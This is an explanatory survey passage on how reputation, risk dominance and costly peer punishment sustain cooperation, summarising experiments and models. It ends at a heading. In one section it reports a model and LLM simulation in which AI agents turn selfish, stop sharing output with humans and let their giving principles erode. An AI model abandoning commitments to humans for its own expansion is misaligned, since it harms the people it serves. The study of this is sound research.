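How people judge a good person who helps a bad one matters a great deal. Under Standing, Dan would not hold Ann's help against her, so his mistake about Bob would not affect his view of her. If she had refused to help Bob, though, Carla would blame her and Dan wouldn't. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that tolerating help given to bad people is crucial when people judge each other privately, because it keeps cooperators from losing their good standing. Only half of the leading eight norms allow such help. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*,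 this tolerance is also the key factor in how quickly a community recovers from a single disagreement.

One remedy is to keep a running score for each person instead of labelling them good or bad. If Dan has seen Bob behave well many times, one misunderstanding lowers Bob's score, but Dan still considers him good. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that such private scores can stabilise cooperation even when observations are noisy.

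Generous scoring also keeps disagreements about Bob from spreading to Ann, because Carla and Dan would both judge her by whether she helped, whatever they think of him. But donors would be only just willing to treat good and bad recipients differently. A community can also use gossip or a public rating system to try to give everyone the same opinions.

### A search through a million moral systems

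Most of this research uses the donation game, where g always equals ℓ. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, also consider other prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken, and stag hunts (where each player does best by matching the other's action). They examine all 65,536 norms that judge a person from the two players' reputations and actions. Pairing each norm with each of 16 strategies gives 1,048,576 "moral systems".

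In the 1,024 systems that stand out as both highly cooperative and highly stable, good people cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones. The norms are also consistent, meaning that observers judge a person good for following the strategy and bad for deviating from it, as long as the partner follows it too. Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. L1 is not, for example, because good people are supposed to refuse to help bad ones, but observers approve whether they refuse or help.

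In some games, a consistent system is stable only if people also cooperate whenever their own reputation is bad, which Peña and colleagues call contrition. Suppose two people with bad reputations meet in a game of chicken. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 2.

Under Stern Judging (L6), two players with bad reputations should both defect. Each gets 0 now, regains a good reputation and gets 3 in the next match. A contrite player cooperates instead and gets 2. Observers disapprove, so the next partner defects, but the contrite player cooperates again, gets another 2 and regains a good reputation. Contrite players can invade because they get 4 over the two matches rather than 3.

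Under Consistent Standing (L2), two bad players should both cooperate, and each gets 3 now and 3 in the next match, or 6 in total. A player who defects instead gets 3.5 and then 2, or 5.5 in total, so neither gains by defecting. When errors in judgement are very rare and people always do what they intend, exactly 256 cooperative systems are stable in all the games that Peña and colleagues consider. Of the leading eight, only L2 is among them.

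These results assume that everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation. They may not hold when opinions are private, because L2 lacks the tolerance that matters so much in that case. L1, L3, L4 and L7 have that tolerance, but in stag hunts they are vulnerable to people who cooperate with everyone. The best norm therefore depends on how a community shares information as well as on the game it plays.

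### Ratings in online markets

Online marketplaces put these ideas into practice. Clark and colleagues cite studies of eBay and Yelp that found that users with better ratings attract more business, even after accounting for other differences between users.

eBay's first-order ratings work because only the seller is tempted to cheat when a buyer pays in advance. Buyers can avoid a seller with a bad rating without appearing to cheat. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records can support efficient trade when only one side has a reason to cheat.

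Getting honest ratings is harder. A buyer who will never meet the seller again has little reason to write a review or to lie in one. This changes if the seller can rate the buyer in return. Wolitzky describes a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of eBay transactions in 2006 and 2007. Sellers were especially likely to rate buyers shortly after the buyers rated them, and this pattern was strongest when both ratings were negative. Buyers who expected retaliation had a reason not to report bad service. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers.

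Even so, ratings can remain much too positive. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, although a much larger share of customers had complained to customer service (cited in Pei 2024, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*).

### Newcomers and false names

A bad rating is a weak threat if a trader can escape it by opening a new account. No established trader can then be worse off than a newcomer, so a community that treats newcomers as well as everyone else can't deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem of "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001. Their solution was to have newcomers trade on worse terms for a while.

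For example, newcomers could cooperate in their first match while their established partner defects. Suppose g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, and almost all partners are established. A trader who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 today but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next period. That loss is worth 1.8 today, so cheating leaves the trader worse off. Newcomers are willing to accept the loss in their first match because joining still gives them 0.8 on average, compared with 0 if they always defect.

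Honest newcomers also bear the dues, which lower a match's total payoff from 2 to 1. Wolitzky reports that if players sometimes make mistakes, easily replaced pseudonyms limit how much a community can earn, however patient its members are. Simple dues can bring a community close to that limit.

People can cooperate without any records if they can stay with a partner they trust. But someone could cheat, leave and start again with a new partner. New partners can deter this by defecting on each other for a while before they begin to cooperate. If g = 1 and people remain in the market with probability 0.99 each period, two periods of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff is about 0.98. Expensive gifts at the start of a relationship can serve the same purpose. Ghosh and Ray showed that a moderate number of people who always defect can even help, because the risk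 of meeting one makes people less eager to leave a good partner.

### Short, coarse and erasable records

A short record can be enough. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who each have only two matches, one when young and one when old. The only record is a mark for having defected on a cooperator while young, and only the person's next partner sees it. Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The others are self-interested and always defect when old, since they have no later match.

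Self-interested people may still cooperate when young to avoid the mark. If at least half the population is honest, there is an equilibrium in which all self-interested young people cooperate with unmarked partners. But if the temptation to cheat is high, there can be another equilibrium in which none of them do. For example, both equilibria exist if a player gets 3 from cheating a cooperator and 1 from mutual cooperation, and 60 percent of people are honest. Erasing marks before the next match weakens the incentive to cooperate, and if all marks disappear, every self-interested person defects.

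But removing detail from a record can be useful. Bhaskar and Thomas studied lenders who can see when a borrower defaulted during the past several periods. A borrower whose default is about to disappear from the record has a lot to lose from another one and would probably repay. Lenders therefore have no reason to refuse this person, which shortens the punishment by one period. The same reasoning then applies to borrowers whose default is one period more recent, and so on until no punishment is left. If lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted during those periods, they can't single out the safer borrowers, so cooperation is possible again.

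Records are much less useful when people can tamper with them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. When information from others became unreliable, players tended to ignore it.

Pei studies a more limited kind of tampering, similar to restaurants paying customers to remove bad reviews. After each match, players can erase the new entry in their record but can't invent a better one. Their partners can't tell that anything is missing because they don't know how many matches a player has played.

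A player who can erase bad entries never has to accept a worse reputation, so the only reason to cooperate is to improve it, and a reputation can only get so good. Suppose g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. Each time a player cooperates, their payoff today falls by at least 0.5, so cooperating must raise their average future payoff by at least 0.005. That average lies between 0 and 2, so a player will cooperate at most about 400 times, even over a million matches. Pei proves that people who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate, even if they are extremely patient.

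People with careers of intermediate length can do better if g > ℓ. In Pei's equilibrium, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect against everyone, while juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Juniors accept this because they will soon be seniors. But if people stay too long, there are so many seniors that becoming one is no longer attractive.

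If g ≤ ℓ, no such arrangement is robust to small private differences in people's payoffs. The condition is the opposite for permanent first-order records, which can support cooperation in a strict equilibrium only if g < ℓ.

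## Which equilibrium gets played

Good records make cooperation possible, but players don't have to act on them. If everyone expects everyone else to defect regardless of anyone's standing, universal defection is still an equilibrium, just as it is between fixed partners. The folk theorem shows that efficient play can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that players will reach it.

Theorists who need a prediction often assume that players will settle on the best equilibrium available. Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, described this in 1988 as a natural method for firms that collude tacitly. If the assumption were correct, incentives would be the only source of inefficiency, and a norm that merely selects an equilibrium could not improve the outcome.

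### What people do when cooperation is an equilibrium

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the assumption with data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated games, partners stayed together for the whole game, saw each other's actions and knew the probability that the game would continue. The data, which also include some one-shot games, cover 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a game, by how many games they had played.

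| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation can't be an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation can be an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |

People respond to the incentives the theory describes, and more strongly with experience. For a dilemma with g = ℓ = 0.5, the pooled data imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. This explains why early experiments, in which subjects played only one game under each set of conditions, found that repetition made little difference.

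But players often fail to find the best equilibrium. Even in the fifteenth game, which 1,030 of the subjects played, almost half of those who could have sustained cooperation began by defecting. Efficient play is even less common than individual cooperation, because it requires both partners to cooperate. If 53 percent of people cooperate and partners choose independently, both cooperate in 28 percent of pairs.

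Cooperation rates also varied widely around the average from one treatment to another. In one treatment with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, none of the 20 subjects cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In another, with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 1/3, 86 percent of the 48 subjects did. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both, since grim trigger only requires δ to be at least 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

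### How confident a player has to be

The grim trigger threshold leaves out ℓ because it is derived for players who are certain of each other's strategies. Real players have reason to worry about ℓ because they face strategic uncertainty: they don't know which equilibrium strategy the others will follow.

Suppose a player considers only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. The player's average payoffs are:

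| | Other follows grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player follows grim trigger** | 1 | −(1 − δ)ℓ |
| **Player always defects** | (1 − δ)(1 + g) | 0 |

If the player believes that the other follows grim trigger with probability p, grim trigger is the better choice when

p − (1 − p)(1 − δ)ℓ ≥ p(1 − δ)(1 + g).

Solving for p gives the smallest share of cooperators that a player must expect before cooperating pays:

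p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

This is the calculation Embrey and colleagues used for games with a known last round, except that the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), replaces the actual number.

In the game where nobody cooperated, p* is 2/2.5, or 0.8, so cooperating is the better choice only if a player is at least 80 percent sure that the other will cooperate. Someone who cooperates with a defector loses 8 immediately, while mutual cooperation is expected to last only four rounds. In the game where 86 percent cooperated, p* is about 0.05, so cooperating is the better choice unless the player is almost certain that the other will defect.

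Game theorists call a strategy risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to follow either of two strategies. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the concept in 1988 for choosing between equilibria. Grim trigger is risk dominant against always defecting when p* is at most 1/2, which means

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

With g = ℓ = 1, grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, but it becomes risk dominant only at δ = 2/3. Between these values, both players would be better off cooperating, yet a player with no idea what the other will do should defect.

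The calculation would be the same with tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger, because none of the four payoffs in the table would change. Considering only two strategies is therefore less restrictive than it looks. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates of the strategies people used in 17 treatments. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most behaviour in 15 of them.

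### How well risk dominance predicts cooperation

Risk dominance separates the pooled games better than the equilibrium condition does:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is not risk dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation is risk dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. With g and δ held constant, raising the possible loss ℓ by 1 lowered first-round cooperation in the seventh game by about 8 percentage points. Strategic uncertainty explains this effect, but the equilibrium condition does not.

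Risk dominance does not guarantee high cooperation, however. In a game with δ = 0.875, g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, a player needs to be only 35 percent sure that the other will cooperate (p* = 0.35), yet just about a third of the subjects cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. Among games where cooperation was risk dominant (p* below 1/2), each increase of 10 percentage points in p* lowered first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game by about 11 percentage points. Above 1/2, changes in p* had no clear effect.

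*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczon, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) describes the range of beliefs that favour always defecting, measured by p*, as an experimentally validated predictor of behaviour in two-player games. But the distance between δ and the risk dominance threshold predicts behaviour about as well, and the two measures are so closely correlated in existing experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette couldn't tell which was better.

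To establish a norm of cooperation, a group has to get people to expect that at least a fraction p* of others will cooperate. With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, that fraction is only one in nine. At δ = 0.6, it is two in three, so a campaign that raised people's expectations from 20 to 60 percent would still fail.

### How early experience shapes expectations

People form these expectations partly from their own experience. In the pooled data, subjects whose previous partner had begun by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even though they usually had a different partner. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of five also raised the probability of cooperation by about 6 percentage points, even though the length of one game doesn't predict the length of the next.

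Luck can therefore have lasting effects. If people begin with expectations close to p*, a few cooperative partners could lead one group towards cooperation while a few defectors lead an otherwise identical group away from it. Over time, cooperation tended to rise in games where it was risk dominant and to fall slightly in the others.

Efficient play in one game may not lead to efficient play in another. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (2017) reports an experiment with anonymous, randomly matched players in which efficient play in a repeated stag hunt did not carry over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People who have learned to trust each other when nobody gains by cheating may have learned little about how the same people will act when they can gain by it.

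### Removing doubt about the other player

If strategic uncertainty were the only obstacle to cooperation, people who knew the other player's strategy would cooperate whenever doing so gave them a higher payoff. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested this in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against a computer that followed grim trigger. They explained the strategy, checked that participants understood it and displayed the computer's next action before every choice.

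The payoffs correspond to g = 1 and ℓ = 1/3, so a player who cares only about money should always cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below. The participants, 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers, each played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. Cooperation was the best choice in eight of the games.

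Only two of the students and one of the online workers made the best choice every time. The students' first-round cooperation still rose sharply with δ, from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from the pooled data that cooperation among experienced people facing a human partner would rise from 16 to 63 percent.

At δ = 0.7, certainty about the opponent seems to remove roughly a third of the shortfall from full cooperation, though this estimate compares separate experiments. About a quarter of students still defected at the start, even though cooperating with the computer was safe and defecting reduced their earnings. At δ = 0.7, always cooperating earned 250 points on average, and always defecting earned 190.

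More than half of each group also cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4, even though always defecting earned 140 points on average and always cooperating earned 125. They can't have done so out of kindness to the computer or in the hope of influencing it. Some of the cooperation in one-shot experiments may therefore be error rather than generosity.

The students made two further kinds of mistake in their later choices. About half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of it. Others began by cooperating and then defected in what they guessed would be the last round. Such guesses have no basis when the probability of another round never changes, but they became more common with experience. In an experiment with human partners, this kind of defection could be mistaken for a loss of trust.

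Because the frequent changes in δ might have confused participants, Duffy and colleagues ran laboratory sessions in which another group of students played four games in a row at each δ. These sessions also used higher values of δ, but cooperation at δ = 0.85 was still only 78 percent. In a related online experiment, *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) found that a theoretical threshold predicted people's cooperation better when they faced an algorithm that maximised profit.

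These mistakes also matter when people play each other. If a quarter of players would defect even against a partner they could trust completely, the chance that a partner cooperates is at most 0.75, so cooperating is a bad choice in a game where p* is 0.8.

### The evolutionary case for efficiency

Theories of selection are attempts to explain where expectations come from. In evolutionary theories, successful strategies spread through reproduction or imitation rather than deliberate choice. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite work by Fudenberg and Maskin in 1990 and by Binmore and Samuelson in 1992 that concluded that, under certain conditions, only cooperative strategies can be evolutionarily stable in a repeated game.

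Patience favours cooperation because it allows newcomers who follow grim trigger to spread through a population that always defects, however few the newcomers are. A newcomer who meets a defector loses ℓ once and then defects too. Two newcomers who meet recognise each other by their first cooperative act and cooperate forever. If players don't discount the future, a single loss has no effect on their average payoff, so newcomers earn as much against defectors as defectors do, and more against each other.

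With discounting, the newcomers must make up at least a share p* of the population. When g = ℓ = 1, p* is about 1 percent at δ = 0.99 and two thirds at δ = 0.6, where a small group of cooperators will die out.

An inefficient norm can be harder to invade than universal defection. Suppose everyone cooperates in odd periods and defects in even ones, and anyone who deviates faces permanent defection. Patient players then average a payoff of about 0.5 per period. Newcomers who signal to each other by cooperating in the second period get about 0 from everyone else. They do better than the rest only if they make up more than a third of the population, and greater patience doesn't lower this share.

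Occasional mistakes weaken the defence. Once a mistake has led two players into permanent defection, they have little to lose by signalling. Newcomers could follow the norm until that happens and only then try to cooperate in every period.

Evolution doesn't necessarily protect an efficient outcome either. In a population that follows grim trigger, people who always cooperate earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, defectors earn more than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 percent of the population. The problem resembles second-order free-riding, because unconditional cooperators rely on others to deter defection.

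### Rare mistakes and the safer equilibrium

The evolutionary argument above tests whether a population can repel one small group of newcomers. Chassang (2026) explains in *Interactive Alignment* that a population may pass this test and still collapse after several unlikely changes in a row. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, developed a different test. They calculated where a finite population spends its time in the long run when people keep making occasional mistakes. The states where it still spends time as mistakes become extremely rare are called stochastically stable.

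Suppose 100 people choose between grim trigger and always defecting. In each generation, they adopt the strategy that does best against the others' current choices, except that each makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 5/6, p* is 0.2. About 20 people must therefore choose grim trigger by mistake in the same generation to move the population from defection to cooperation, while about 80 must defect by mistake to move it back. Eighty simultaneous mistakes are so much less likely than 20 that the population will cooperate almost all the time in the long run.

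When p* is above 1/2, the comparison reverses and the population almost always defects. With two strategies, stochastic stability therefore favours the risk dominant equilibrium, which is the efficient one if the future matters enough or the possible loss is small, and the safe one otherwise.

The long run may be too far away to matter. At the mistake rate in this example, the chance that 20 or more people cooperate by mistake in the same generation is less than one in a billion billion. A population that begins with universal defection would stay there for any realistic length of time, even though cooperation is the predicted long-run outcome. In a group of ten, two mistakes are enough, and they coincide about once every 230 generations. Small groups can therefore escape a bad equilibrium much faster, and larger populations may escape too if the small groups within them can influence their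 neighbours.

### Learning to cooperate after a slow start

*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies populations in which a relationship starts again whenever two partners choose different actions. Each player follows a planned sequence of up to m actions and then repeats the last one forever. Sequences that earn more than average become more common.

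A stable sequence that leads to permanent cooperation has to begin with mutual defection, as in markets where people can cheat and leave. Russell and colleagues call this initial phase a hazing period. With g = 1 and very patient players, it must last at least two rounds.

Russell and colleagues prove that permanent defection becomes less likely as players become more patient and can plan longer sequences. In their main example, g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2. If players are very patient and the population starts from a random mixture of all possible sequences, the probability that it ends in permanent defection is at most 1/(2m − 3), where m is the number of actions in a sequence. This bound is one third for sequences of three actions and about 9 percent for sequences of seven.

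Permanent defection is still stable, so a population that starts close to it will stay there. The result is encouraging only for populations that begin with a wide variety of behaviour. Populations also don't usually reach the most efficient sequence. With seven actions, 16 cooperative sequences are stable, and simulations most often led to ones with more initial defection than necessary. The loss is small for patient players. At δ = 0.99, six rounds of defection followed by permanent cooperation still give an average of 0.94 on the scale where steady cooperation is worth 1.

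Accidental restarts do more damage, because partners who trust each other must go through the hazing period again. If a relationship restarts by accident in 10 percent of rounds, the upper limit on the probability of permanent defection never falls below about 6 percent, however patient the players are and however far ahead they plan. If accidents happen in at least half of all rounds, no cooperative sequence is stable in this example.

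Other ways of learning can lead to different outcomes. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, which estimate from experience how much each action earns in each situation and mostly choose the one with the higher estimate. With standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma studied, and significantly less in eight. The gap was widest where cooperation was risky or not an equilibrium. Algorithms with more experimentation sometimes cooperated more than people when δ and the reward for mutual cooperation were both very high.

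Some pairs of algorithms learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected, so they kept alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pattern disappeared when the algorithms learned in larger groups with changing partners, and many algorithms then adopted grim trigger. The equilibrium a population reaches may therefore depend on whom its members learn with as well as on the payoffs.

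*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models' normalised efficiency averaged 0.07 in one-shot games and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. With reputation, where partners changed but could see each other's records, it reached only 0.23 to 0.32, and the models did slightly worse when the records included more about partners' own past partners. Letting a mediator act for those who agreed to it raised the average to 0.70, and binding contracts with payments between players raised it to 0.80. In theory, all of these arrangements can support efficient play, though reputation requires sufficiently detailed records, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which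 the more successful models became more common, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. They didn't run this simulation for reputation. Without any of the arrangements, selection lowered payoffs further.

### Norms that their followers can't afford

A norm of punishing outsiders can fail the test of rare mistakes even if it easily keeps a single deviator from spreading. Chassang shows this in a model of AI agents that must trade with each other to produce anything. Agents that expand faster become more common. Selfish agents use all their output to expand, while norm enforcers give a fixed share to humans and refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same norm, including its rule about whom to trade with.

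A single selfish agent among enforcers finds nobody to trade with and dies out. But selfish agents trade with each other and keep everything they produce. If enforcers give away half their output, they grow faster than selfish agents only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. The norm collapses once a third of the agents turn selfish, and restoring it requires two thirds to adopt it at the same time. As random changes become very rare, a population of ten spends only about 0.2 percent of its time following the norm, and larger populations spend less.

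The sacrifice causes this imbalance. If the norm required no gifts, the tipping point would be one half, and if following it made trade between members more productive, the norm would have the advantage. A norm that raises its followers' payoffs can therefore survive mistakes that would destroy a norm whose benefits go to others.

Chassang proposes a less rigid version, in which "pragmatic" enforcers give to humans and exclude outsiders only while enforcers are a large majority, and otherwise behave like selfish agents. They lose nothing by being in the minority, so they can survive it and return to the norm later. If they give away half of their output, they must stop giving when their share of the population falls below two thirds. As random changes become rare, the population then spends at least half of its time following the norm.

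In simulations, a language model made decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds and repeatedly revised each farm's guiding principles. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about 4,330 units in total, compared with 3,470 for strict enforcers and 2,370 for agents that gave without enforcing. But giving declined under every version. There are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it, so the theory's assumption that agents gain and lose the norm at equal rates was probably too optimistic.

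### Competition between groups

Groups that have settled on different equilibria may also compete. Suppose villagers in some places cooperate and earn an average payoff of 1 per period, while those elsewhere defect and average 0. Nobody in a defecting village gains by changing alone. But cooperative villages may grow faster, attract imitators or win conflicts, and cooperation can then spread even if it isn't risk dominant.

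Competition between groups favours the efficient equilibrium only if the villages remain different from each other. A village stays cooperative as long as newcomers who always defect make up less than a share 1 − p* of its population. That limit is 90% when p* is 0.1, but only 20% when p* is 0.8. Competition is therefore most reliable where cooperation is already fairly safe or where few people move.

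Selection among groups also favours only norms that help a group compete. A cartel that overcharges its customers may outgrow a less disciplined one, while a group that gives its output to outsiders falls behind. Chassang contrasts the norm of giving to humans with a 2003 model by Boyd and colleagues, in which people give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't cooperate. Punishers earn less than group members who leave the punishing to them, but groups with enough punishers sustain cooperation and do better than other groups. In that model, punishment can spread if its benefit to the group outweighs the punishers' loss.

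## Costly punishment by peers in experiments

Experiments with public goods games test whether real people punish others at their own expense, as agents do in Boyd and colleagues' model, and whether the punishment benefits their groups.

Following grim trigger is in a player's own interest once cooperation has broken down, but in these experiments people pay to reduce someone else's earnings after seeing what everyone contributed. In the last round, or among people who will never meet again, punishing can't earn the punisher anything, so a self-interested player would never do it. If people punish anyway, they must care about something other than their own earnings. In earlier rounds with fixed partners, they may also punish to make free riders contribute later.

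### Punishing people one won't meet again

Fehr and Gächter had people play ten rounds of their four-person game with punishment and ten without it. Each member could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, and increasing amounts up to 30 for ten. "Partners" stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while "strangers" changed groups at random after every round. Even partners couldn't build individual reputations, because the computer shuffled the order of the contributions it displayed.

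The option to punish raised average contributions (out of 20 tokens) in both settings:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Strangers, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Partners, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Partners, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among partners, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two thirds of their earnings in that round. Partners who were punished after holding back tokens contributed more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

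The last round is the same game for partners and strangers, because no rounds follow it. Yet 82.5 percent of partners contributed everything, while strangers' contributions were spread over the whole range. The partners had developed a shared standard over the previous nine rounds and kept to it even though doing so could no longer affect later play.

Strangers had a small chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two people met twice. Contributions were similar, and people still punished in the last round. In a 2002 follow-up that also ruled out repeated meetings, more than 80% of participants punished someone at least once.

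Fehr and Gächter think that anger is the immediate cause of punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18. Average anger was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 when the others had contributed between 3 and 7. These answers match the pattern of punishment, but they are about imagined situations and don't prove that anger caused people to punish.

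### When punishment pays for the group

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group better off, because punishment destroys value. In many later experiments, a punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from someone else, so the group loses 4. In the four-person game, each contributed token brings the group a net gain of 0.6. If members contribute c tokens and assign p points each on average, their average earnings are

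20 + 0.6c − 4p.

A punishment point therefore has to bring in 4/0.6, or about 6.7, additional tokens of contributions before the group breaks even.

Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. Each contributor assigns the free rider two points, and these six points cost the group 6 × 4 = 24 tokens. If the free rider then contributes all 20 tokens, the group gains 12 tokens per round and recovers its loss in two rounds. But if the free rider contributes only 4.6 tokens more, the average response among Fehr and Gächter's partners, the group gains about 2.8 tokens per round and takes nine rounds to recover the loss.

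The threat of punishment alone can also raise contributions. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, but earnings were at first roughly 40 percent lower than without punishment. Partners began to gain from punishment in round 4 and strangers only in round 9. By the last round, partners earned about 20 percent more than without punishment and strangers about 10 percent more.

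Most early experiments were too short for such gains to outweigh the initial losses. Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed these experiments in *Winners don’t punish* (2008) and found only one in which punishment had raised average payoffs. Later that year, Gächter, Renner and Sefton published a test of whether length was the reason. Their 207 participants played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. According to *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008), the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens in the 10-round game but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round. In the 50-round game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3.

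Each token contributed in this experiment produced a net gain of 0.5 tokens for the group. The additional contributions were therefore worth 1.8 tokens per person per round in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. Comparing these gains with the changes in earnings implies that punishment destroyed about 6.5 tokens per person per round in the short game, but less than 2 in the long one.

Even in their first ten rounds, players in the long game contributed more and punished less than players in the short game. They seem to have responded to the prospect of many more rounds together, as the theory of repeated games predicts, and not just to their growing experience. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and last round.

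Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, confirmed the gain with groups of four students in Melbourne who played for 30 rounds. Their averages allow us to separate the benefits of punishment from its costs, in tokens per person and round:

| | Gain from higher contributions | Loss from punishment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1–15** | 3.86 | 3.85 | about 0 |
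| **Rounds 16–30** | 6.19 | 1.17 | 5.02 |

Contributions continued to rise in the second half, while the loss from punishment fell by more than two thirds because the threat was credible and people rarely had to carry it out.

### Retaliation

In these experiments, people who were punished couldn't easily retaliate, because they didn't know who had punished them and each round allowed only one opportunity to punish. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also ran a version in which everyone could see who had punished whom and respond immediately. Members kept the same identification number for all 30 rounds, and each round continued until people stopped punishing each other.

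Contributions averaged 12.6 tokens, close to the 13.5 with one anonymous opportunity to punish. But some groups got into feuds, so spending on punishment didn't decline. Earnings weren't significantly higher than in groups that couldn't punish at all, even in the second half of the game. However, with only ten groups in each condition, earnings also didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of punishment, so the experiment is only weak evidence that retaliation eliminated the gain.

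### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people punish those who contribute as much as they do or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared how common it was in 16 cities. The 1,120 students in the study played ten rounds of the four-person game with punishment and ten without, under the same rules in every city.

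People punished free riders to a broadly similar extent in all cities, but antisocial punishment varied widely. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In Muscat and Athens, people punished high contributors about as much as low contributors. The effect of punishment on average contributions varied accordingly:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
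| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Where contributions didn't rise, any tokens that people spent on punishment or lost to it made the group poorer. A city's contributions without punishment poorly predicted its contributions with punishment. When students couldn't punish, those in Melbourne contributed the least and those in Muscat contributed twice as much, but when they could, the Melbourne students contributed more than the Muscat students.

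Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Across all cities, people who had received more punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, although they couldn't know who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also consider other motives, including a dislike of do-gooders who make others look bad and a wish to earn more than everyone else. Some antisocial punishment may have been meant to raise contributions. For example, a member who contributes 5 tokens might punish another who contributes 6 because both amounts are too low.

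Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The students may have brought different norms to the experiment, since first-round contributions were already lower in cities where antisocial punishment later became common. But these are correlations across a small number of student groups, so they can't establish that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment.

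### Cheaper ways to punish

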